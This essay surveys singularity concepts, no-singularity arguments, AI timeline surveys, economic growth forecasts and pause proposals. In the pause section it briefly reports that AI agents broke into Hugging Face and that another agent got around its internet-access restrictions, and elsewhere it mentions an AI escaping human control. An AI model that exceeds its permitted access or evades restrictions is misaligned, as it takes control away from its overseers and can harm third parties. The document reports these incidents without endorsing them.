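Suleyman has called a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and escapes human control "the anti-goal". If every developer avoided building one, the intelligence explosion Good described would not happen. AI might still help design its successors, but people would have to approve each step, which would limit the speed. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater, because people would be holding back a process they could start.

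The other meanings of the word give different answers, and they also separate the three humanist versions.

| Kind of singularity | Enhanced people | Bounded AI | Complementary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's self-improving loop | Possible, if better minds design better enhancements | No, if people control each step | No |
| Vinge's limit on prediction | Yes, for anyone not enhanced | Mostly no, if people can follow the reasoning | No |
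| Kurzweil's transformation of human life | Yes | Possible | Possible, but gradual |
| Explosive economic growth | Possible | Possible, if AI can replace most labour | Unlikely while people remain a bottleneck |

Suleyman's essay refers to Nadella's hope of raising global growth to 10 percent a year, which would double the world economy about every seven years. That rate is only a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth, but far higher than the world as a whole has ever experienced. A bounded superintelligence could therefore change the economy enormously while people still understood and directed it.

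Siddarth and colleagues reject the singularity even as a goal. They want "an ecology rather than an eschatology", in which many technologies and ways of life develop side by side. In their version, humans keep authority only if no one ever builds the kind of system that Suleyman hopes to contain.

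## No-singularity trajectories

People who expect no singularity make at least five different claims, and evidence against one often does not weaken the others. Some think machines will never reach general intelligence. Others expect progress to level off, or to bring great changes slowly. People might also refuse or delay a singularity, or a catastrophe might prevent it.

| Claim | What would refute it |
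|---|---|
| Machines can't reach general intelligence | A system learns and does nearly every kind of mental work, including work nobody prepared it for |
| Progress levels off | Capability keeps rising as fast as before after the growth of chips, energy and data has slowed |
| Change is large but gradual | Within a few years of a technical advance, economic growth rises several-fold or most occupations lose their workers |
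| People refuse or delay it | A developer builds a self-improving superintelligence in spite of the restrictions |
| Catastrophe cuts it short | The break comes before any catastrophe, or survivors rebuild and then bring it about |

Only the claim that a singularity is impossible rules one out permanently. The other claims could hold for decades and then fail. A claim that progress will level off also needs a date, because without one its supporters can always say the plateau is still to come.

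### Is general machine intelligence impossible?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". From the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that explicit rules could never reproduce the skills people acquire through experience. Lucas and Penrose relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They thought mathematicians could see that such statements were true, and so could do something no machine can.

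Results from 2026 count heavily against Lovelace's objection. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that the others might contain errors. Dreyfus was largely right about the hand-written rules of his time, but his objection no longer applies to current models, which learn from examples. The argument from Gödel's theorem concerns what a machine can prove in principle, so it is harder to test and doesn't predict that machines will fail at any particular job, such as designing a better AI system.

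The evidence better supports a more modest doubt, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that AI has improved rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, leaving a growing gap between these and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues limit their conclusion to current agents and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

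### What could make progress level off

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) expected the slow pace of experiments and manufacturing to cause very significant slowdowns after 2030. Without these bottlenecks, he projected a singularity by 2035.

Energy is the easiest limit to calculate. If AI used half a percent of the world's electricity and its demand doubled every year, it would need 4 percent after three years, 32 percent after six, and more than the whole supply after eight. More efficient chips and new power stations would delay this, but not for long at that rate. Chip production can't keep doubling quickly either, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and a new factory takes years to build.

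Training data may also run short. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A shortage would therefore matter most in fields where answers have to be checked with patients, customers or experiments.

METR saw no sign of these limits at Anthropic in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), however, that finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR's researchers, who had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times, had no confidence in it. Even if the finding is correct, progress could still slow in the 2030s.

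If the supply of chips and energy stopped growing, AI progress would continue for as long as AI research could sustain itself on existing machines. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a blog post from September 2026, estimates that the feedback loop from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. Cunningham and colleagues put the gap at less than a factor of two, so its size is very uncertain. METR's measurements don't settle the question, since Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Naam rejects only the intelligence explosion and still expects extremely rapid progress.

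### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones considered a limit that has nothing to do with machines. If people have fewer than about two children per couple, the population eventually shrinks, and so does the number of people who can find new ideas. Let A be the stock of ideas and N the number of researchers, with a constant a. A simple version of the model is

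growth rate of A = a × N / A^β

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If N falls at a rate n and ideas grow at a rate g today, the stock of ideas never exceeds (1 + β × g/n)^(1/β) times its present size, or e^(g/n) times if β is zero. The table assumes that ideas now grow by 2 percent a year and that living standards rise in proportion to them.

| Living standards (today = 1) | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
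|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, constant population | 2.7 | 7.4 | no limit |
| β = 0, population falls 1% a year | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| β = 3, constant population | 1.6 | 1.9 | no limit |
| β = 3, population falls 1% a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Estimates for the American economy put β near 3. In that case, people would never become twice as rich as they are now, and the population would shrink towards zero. Jones called this outcome the "Empty Planet".

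Population decline acts very slowly. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, and a population that falls by 1 percent a year takes about 70 years to halve. Machines could also make up for the missing researchers. If AI systems now did 1 percent as much research as people do, and that amount doubled every year, they would do more than all human researchers after seven years. Population decline can therefore prevent a singularity only if something else first stops machines from doing research, in which case the decline would make the resulting stagnation much harder to escape.

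### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for large but gradual change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because these transformed the world over decades and people stayed in control of them. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it.

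Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products and from adoption, when people and firms change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. A new method might read scans better than any doctor, but a hospital would still need a tested product and staff who knew when to overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow economic effects even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. They accept that AI might one day speed up AI research without limit, but think a gradual rise in automation is more likely. Much of their argument is compatible with an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

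Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, explains that factory owners at first swapped the steam engine for an electric power source. The large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around the assembly line, with power wherever they needed it, and changed how they trained and hired workers.

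More recent cases show how the outside world slows learning. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved in a similar way, by learning from data collected while driving, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. The software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

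Adoption also looks modest when measured by how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The Anthropic Institute's figure of 1.4 percent for mid-2026 falls within the same range, although the two measures differ. So far, these figures support the gradual view.

Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system could advise a firm on how to reorganise, which weakens the comparison with electricity. A new firm could also build itself around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each one, and that privacy rules limit how much firms can share. These obstacles would slow adoption in established firms, but would protect them less from new competitors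 that don't need their old habits.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They think there are only a few fields, such as chess, in which AI working alone will far outperform people who use AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which people give a small sum to charity, because people often do that voluntarily. An AI system could therefore refute their prediction about persuasion by routinely talking people out of their savings, but not by raising more money than any human fundraiser.

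### Critics of the normal view

The journalist Derek Thompson broadly accepts the argument about jobs. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) says he thinks the dangers of AI are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan responded with a long reply on safety in their newsletter, where they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. The benefits of AI could therefore arrive over decades while some of its harms arrive within months.

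Other critics object to the word "normal". In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk says that something on the scale of electricity still seems rather abnormal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the idea is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain the idea's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the idea is wrong. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, objects from the opposite side, refusing the label altogether. The label is open to this objection because it is partly a recommendation, and calling a technology normal can make its adoption seem settled before teachers or workers have agreed to it.

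The most direct challenge to no-singularity trajectories concerns the speed of AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind after watching AI improve at tasks with checkable answers, and he thinks it will improve similarly at AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he accepts that models are less productive because they are weak at learning on the job. His forecast thus depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like most jobs. Kapoor and colleagues try to find out whether it is by testing AI on open-ended research.

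Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position somewhat as capabilities have grown. In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also described a final stage of adaptation that takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. By November, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and had founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement.

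The exception for a discontinuity makes the framework harder to refute, because its defenders could say that any rapid transformation was the discontinuity they had excluded. Software engineering offers a fairer test. If most software firms reorganised completely within three or four years, without a self-improving AI system, that would be strong evidence against the claim that adaptation takes decades.

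### Has the singularity already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. In that period, technology grew in ways that even geniuses couldn't predict, human life changed profoundly, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. He also points to markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems that process information ceaselessly and keep expanding, though they are not intelligent as people are.

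The economist Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea but applies it to a longer period. He describes a first stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010 that set the pattern of modern life.

The industrial revolution fits Kurzweil's definition well, since it transformed human life irreversibly. It partly fits Vinge's, because nobody in 1750 could have predicted computers, but no greater-than-human intelligence caused the change, unless a market counts as one. It doesn't fit Good's, because machines didn't design better machines. Whether it counts as a singularity for economists depends on how they measure it. World growth rose from a small fraction of one percent a year to about 3 percent, a larger proportional increase than from 3 to 30 percent, but the rise took about two centuries.

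Makrehchi argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) that no past transition was a singularity in the strict sense, because new norms and institutions eventually brought each one under control. Shalizi could reply that the need for new institutions shows how deep the break was.

If a singularity can take 150 years, people may live through one without noticing it, and a gradual change can still be a singularity. Narayanan says that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, so by Shalizi's standard he is predicting a singularity. Requiring that machine intelligence cause the change avoids this result, but it excludes equally large upheavals with other causes.

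Even if Shalizi is right, a second singularity could follow. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* discusses Robin Hanson's idea that economic history is a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last. On that view, the industrial revolution was one of several such shifts, and the next mode might be much faster still.

### Catastrophe

Shalizi dates the end of his singularity to the First World War, but industrial growth continued afterward. The war and the influenza pandemic that followed killed tens of millions of people, yet within a decade the world was producing more than before. The Second World War sped up the development of computers. To end AI development permanently, a catastrophe would therefore have to kill nearly everyone, or destroy so much knowledge and industry that survivors could not rebuild.

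A smaller disaster could cause a long delay. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could stop the supply for years. But engineers elsewhere would still know how chips work, and governments would have a strong reason to build new factories.

Whether a catastrophe caused by AI counts as a no-singularity future depends on how it happens. If people used an ordinary AI system to make a biological weapon and civilisation collapsed, there would have been no singularity. But Good's singularity would have happened if a self-improving system escaped human control and killed everyone.

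### Calls to stop or slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The prohibition could last indefinitely if scientists never agreed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the statement.

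Dario Amodei asked for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

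By then both leading companies had paused some of their work. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

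These pauses show that companies can stop when something goes wrong, but the companies stopped to try to repair safeguards, not to give up the technology. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay. A two-week pause takes up about 4 percent of a year, while METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic was planning new safety and security measures, and noted METR's view that development could by default accelerate further.

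Governments have done little to require restraint. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves. In late September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Neither agreement limits how capable AI systems may be.

### Does delay avoid a singularity or only postpone it?

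A ban prevents a singularity only while it holds. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years and only an 8 percent chance of lasting 50. If the yearly risk is half a percent, the chance of lasting 50 years rises to 78 percent. A ban will therefore prevent a singularity, rather than just delay it, only if it is very hard to break and stays that way.

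Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on who can build advanced AI would be easy to break. Nuclear controls have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the basic methods of building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which ended after court rulings and changes of policy. They would instead build resilience, for example by paying experts to find security flaws in hospital systems and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

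These objections are strongest against attempts to stop the spread of existing capabilities. They are weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which would have to stop only the projects that might produce it. Such projects currently need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could count, but that may change. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 100 in ten years. A lasting ban would then also have to cover research into better algorithms, which would bring it closer to the ban on AI research that Özkural called absurd because he thought it would mean banning computer science.

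A badly designed pause could speed up later progress. If companies stopped training new models for two years but the stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, they would resume with about eleven times as many chips. A pause would avoid this only if it also limited chip production, or if investors stopped buying chips they couldn't use.

Some restraints on technology last. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and 30 years later nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, although many countries have no effective way to stop a determined laboratory. But few people want a human clone, and a company would earn little by making one. Superintelligence could bring enormous profits and military power, so demand for it would not fade by itself. A ban on superintelligence would be more stable if narrower AI systems could supply most of the benefits, as Suleyman hopes, because fewer people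 would have a reason to break it.

Delaying a singularity can change what kind it is, even if the delay doesn't prevent it. Ten more years might give researchers time to find a reliable method of control, or governments time to buy a public share of AI companies. The time might also be wasted, or a war might start. After the delay, the people deciding whether to continue would know more about the risks and could still refuse.

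## What forecasts say, and how earlier ones turned out

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, researchers at the University of Illinois, published an equation under which the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion. The forecast failed even though the equation had closely fitted nearly two thousand years of data, and some forecasts of an economic singularity use the same kind of mathematics.

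### The population equation of 1960

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people who can communicate help one another to survive, so that a larger population grows faster. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As the date approaches 2026.87, the divisor shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. At the start of 2025, 1.87 years remained. Since 1.87^0.99 is about 1.86, the equation gives 179/1.86, or 96 billion people. The real population was 8.2 billion.

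| Start of year | Growth rate in the equation | Population in the equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 2.1% | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 5.9% | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 53% | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The forecast did well for decades. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby wrote in *Science* that population was still above the forecast. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Actual population fell below the forecast around 2000.

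The population growth rate peaked at about 2 percent a year around 1970 and then fell because people had fewer children. An online article, *End of the world in 2026?*, faults the equation for ignoring finite resources, but famine did not cause the slowdown, and birth rates are now lowest in countries with plenty of food. Anyone could also have calculated in 1960 that the equation would run into a biological limit. Even countries with very high birth rates have rarely grown by much more than 4 percent a year without immigration, and the equation's growth rate passes 4 percent in 2002.

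Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the population would literally become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted governments to bring the average family down to just over two children. The world average is now about 2.2 births per woman, so the forecast failed partly because births fell to roughly the level they wanted.

The paper gave its date a margin of error of 5.5 years, which covered uncertainty about the numbers in the equation but not the possibility that the equation would stop applying. Any extrapolation of a historical trend has the same weakness.

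*1960* (Scott Alexander, 2019) describes the slowdown as a cancelled singularity. In his account, falling birth rates broke the feedback loop between population growth and new ideas, and AI might restore it because money could buy AI researchers. This is a reason to take faster growth seriously, but the old growth curve can't be used to predict when it would happen, because the new loop would depend on chips and algorithms rather than births.

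### Extrapolations of world output

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) applied similar equations to population, world output since the year 0, and share prices. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They expected an abrupt change of regime then, not infinite quantities.

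The agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it appears. The output figures came from Brad DeLong, who inferred the early ones largely from population, since nobody measured world output in the year 500. The predicted date also depends on the method. The simplest fits gave 2078 for population and about 2068 for American share prices. To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches, but extra terms make almost any curve fit better.

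They knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, and took this as a sign that the transition had already begun. A forecast is hard to disprove if both acceleration and slowdown count in its favour.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years to fit a model with random shocks. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman read the result as evidence that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and showed that output could collapse instead of exploding in a version that included natural resources.

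The earlier formula for finite-time growth, in which output becomes infinite after 1/(e × g) years, gives a rough check on Roodman's median date of 2047. If e is 0.5, the world economy would have to be growing at 9.5 percent in 2026 to meet that date. It is growing at about 3 percent, which would put the date near 2093. Growth has been too slow for Roodman's median path, though a late acceleration could still make up the difference.

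Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate growth modes. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth thus became about 250 times faster with the move to farming and about 67 times faster with the move to industry. A third transition of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

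Steady growth since 1970 is a problem for Roodman's smooth curve but fits Hanson's theory, in which growth stays steady until the next jump. However, Hanson's theory rests on only two transitions, and the dates and speeds of both are uncertain. It shows that enormous accelerations have happened before, but gives little guidance about when the next will come or whether machines will cause it.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's date

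Forecasts of superhuman machines have a longer record of failure. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That year Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Vinge made a more careful forecast in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It did not appear before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. As of 2026, AI systems outperform the best people at some kinds of work but not all, so his forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

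Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when he thinks the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. It is too early to check either date, but some of his shorter-term forecasts can be checked. In 2020 volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong assessed the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019 and judged more than half of them plainly false. Some, such as natural conversation with computers, came true just a few years late. A similar delay would make the 2045 date wrong without refuting the idea of a singularity.

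Kurzweil's economic predictions are harder to score. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that he set out a quantitative theory of growth in January 2001 but avoided using it to forecast GDP in *The Singularity Is Near*.

### Current timelines

Recent surveys have asked when AI will match or surpass people, but each defines the event differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast.

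| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AI does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers (2023) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
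| AI Impacts, AI researchers (2023) | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system holds a convincing conversation, passes school-level tests and learns a difficult video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour test as a human, assembles a model car, and does well on expert questions and programming problems | 2032 |

The institute's dates are conditional on most of its panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. Its experts gave that an 80 percent chance, and combining the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. AI Impacts also told its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so its dates don't account for wars and other disasters.

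AI Impacts' dates for all tasks and all jobs are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers gave impressions that changed with the wording, rather than calculating from a consistent picture of the future. Even so, their answers moved a long way in response to events. In the survey a year earlier, the median date for all tasks was 2060.

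In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. These figures bear more directly on Good's argument than the milestones above, none of which is a singularity, and they fit a slow version of it better than a fast one.

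Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

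This record is a good reason to move forecasts for similar benchmarks earlier. It is a weaker reason to move forecasts for the whole economy earlier, where Good and Simon predicted change too soon. Benchmark tasks have answers that can be marked, and developers work directly on them.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Answering the questions took eight hours on average. The researchers had invited 4,866 experts, so those who answered may not be typical. Only two of the economists were in the group the researchers classed as well known.

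Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not people were using it that way. A task counted as within AI's abilities only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a human.

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
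- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days. According to the project's own summary, Karger and colleagues included AI that matches highly competent chief executives and robots that can do all the tasks in an automated factory.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows median forecasts of annual US growth for 2045 to 2049. Respondents also estimated a growth rate that had only a 10 percent chance of being exceeded, and the last column shows the median of those estimates.

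| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

For 2025 to 2029, the economists' median forecasts of annual growth under the three scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Without assuming any scenario, they expected 2.5 percent in both periods. An extra percentage point of growth compounds, and the rapid scenario would make the economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expected. But no group's median comes near 30 percent growth. Individual AI experts differed much more, and a quarter of them forecast growth of at least 10 percent in the rapid scenario.

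The economists explained that firms take decades to adopt new technologies, and also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are reasonable arguments about the 2020s, but weaker reasons to expect 3.5 percent growth almost twenty years after robots become able to do most physical work. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures shown on the survey page.

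Other economists hold the same two beliefs. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, yet expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Coey describes papers in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

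### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham compiled 14 published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Daron Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest, with AI adding 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Epoch AI's is the highest, with AI adding 30 points to economic growth. Cunningham concluded that the forecasters disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become.

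Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He assumed that automating a task would save 27 percent of its labour costs. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, the total gain is about 0.7 percent over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assumed that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, and their model produced growth of 18 percent a year. The two forecasts assume such different machine capabilities that both could be right about the economics.

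But Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with different readings of the evidence, and their median estimate was almost ten times his. A model's forecast may also differ from what its author expects. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch's model, said he did not expect 30 percent growth over the next ten years.

Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine the same AI and reached the opposite conclusion from Cunningham's. About 84 percent of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for only 0.3 percent.

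A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so small. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of at least 20 percent, and another quarter gave it less than 7 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. But when the economists assumed rapid progress, a quarter of their growth forecasts were below 2.9 percent and a quarter were above 4.5 percent, a gap of at least 1.6 points.

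The result therefore depends partly on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would have modest effects. If they all expected such AI to raise growth by 27 points, the same disagreement about how likely it is would change expected growth by 3.5 points. Cunningham's explanation better fits the gap between Acemoglu and Epoch, while Karger's better fits the differences among economists who accept the same description of AI.

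People could also interpret the scenarios differently. Two people could both assume "rapid" progress while one imagined machines that barely qualified and the other imagined far more capable ones, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations showed a broadly similar understanding of the scenarios.

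In a second survey, in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice as much as in the main study, but still forecast overall growth of 2.5 percent to 2030. The two surveys had different respondents, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind about AI without changing their growth forecast.

### What bond yields could reveal

Financial markets offer another source of evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so expected growth should raise interest rates. A standard model gives

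r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when people expect 2 percent growth, and 31 percent when they expect 30 percent.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect AI to transform the world soon. They pointed out that an expected catastrophe would also raise interest rates, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Low long-term rates would then be evidence against both outcomes.

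The test is much better at detecting whether investors are confident of rapid growth than whether they think it is possible. Suppose consumption will grow by 2 percent a year for twenty years, then by either 2 or 30 percent a year for the next ten. With the same ρ and θ, the yield on a thirty-year bond depends on how likely investors think the faster growth is.

| Chance of the boom | Yield after inflation |
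|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A bond's payment would be worth little to people who had become thirty times as rich, so buyers value it mainly for the case where explosive growth doesn't happen. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with investors being confident of explosive growth. But a 10 percent chance of such growth would add only a third of a percentage point to the yield, which investors could easily mistake for the effect of central bank policy or government borrowing.

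Expected inequality weakens the test further. If AI enriched a few owners while most people feared for their wages, those people might save more, which would keep interest rates low even as output grew rapidly. A trader who spotted the market's mistake might also have to wait many years to profit, and few investors can hold a losing position for that long.

### Forecasts of ownership and human authority

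Karger and colleagues asked what share of wealth the richest tenth of American households will own. The economists' median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 80 percent, up from 71 percent in 2023. They expected labour's share of income to fall from 55 to 45 percent, and the AI experts expected it to fall to 40 percent. An economy in which 40 percent of income still comes from work is far from fully automated.

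These figures measure inequality, not who owns the machines. If the public owned every AI company, labour's share of income would fall just as it would under private ownership, because the income would still go to capital. Household wealth would exclude the public's holdings, so the richest tenth could own 80 percent of private wealth even if the public owned most of the machines.

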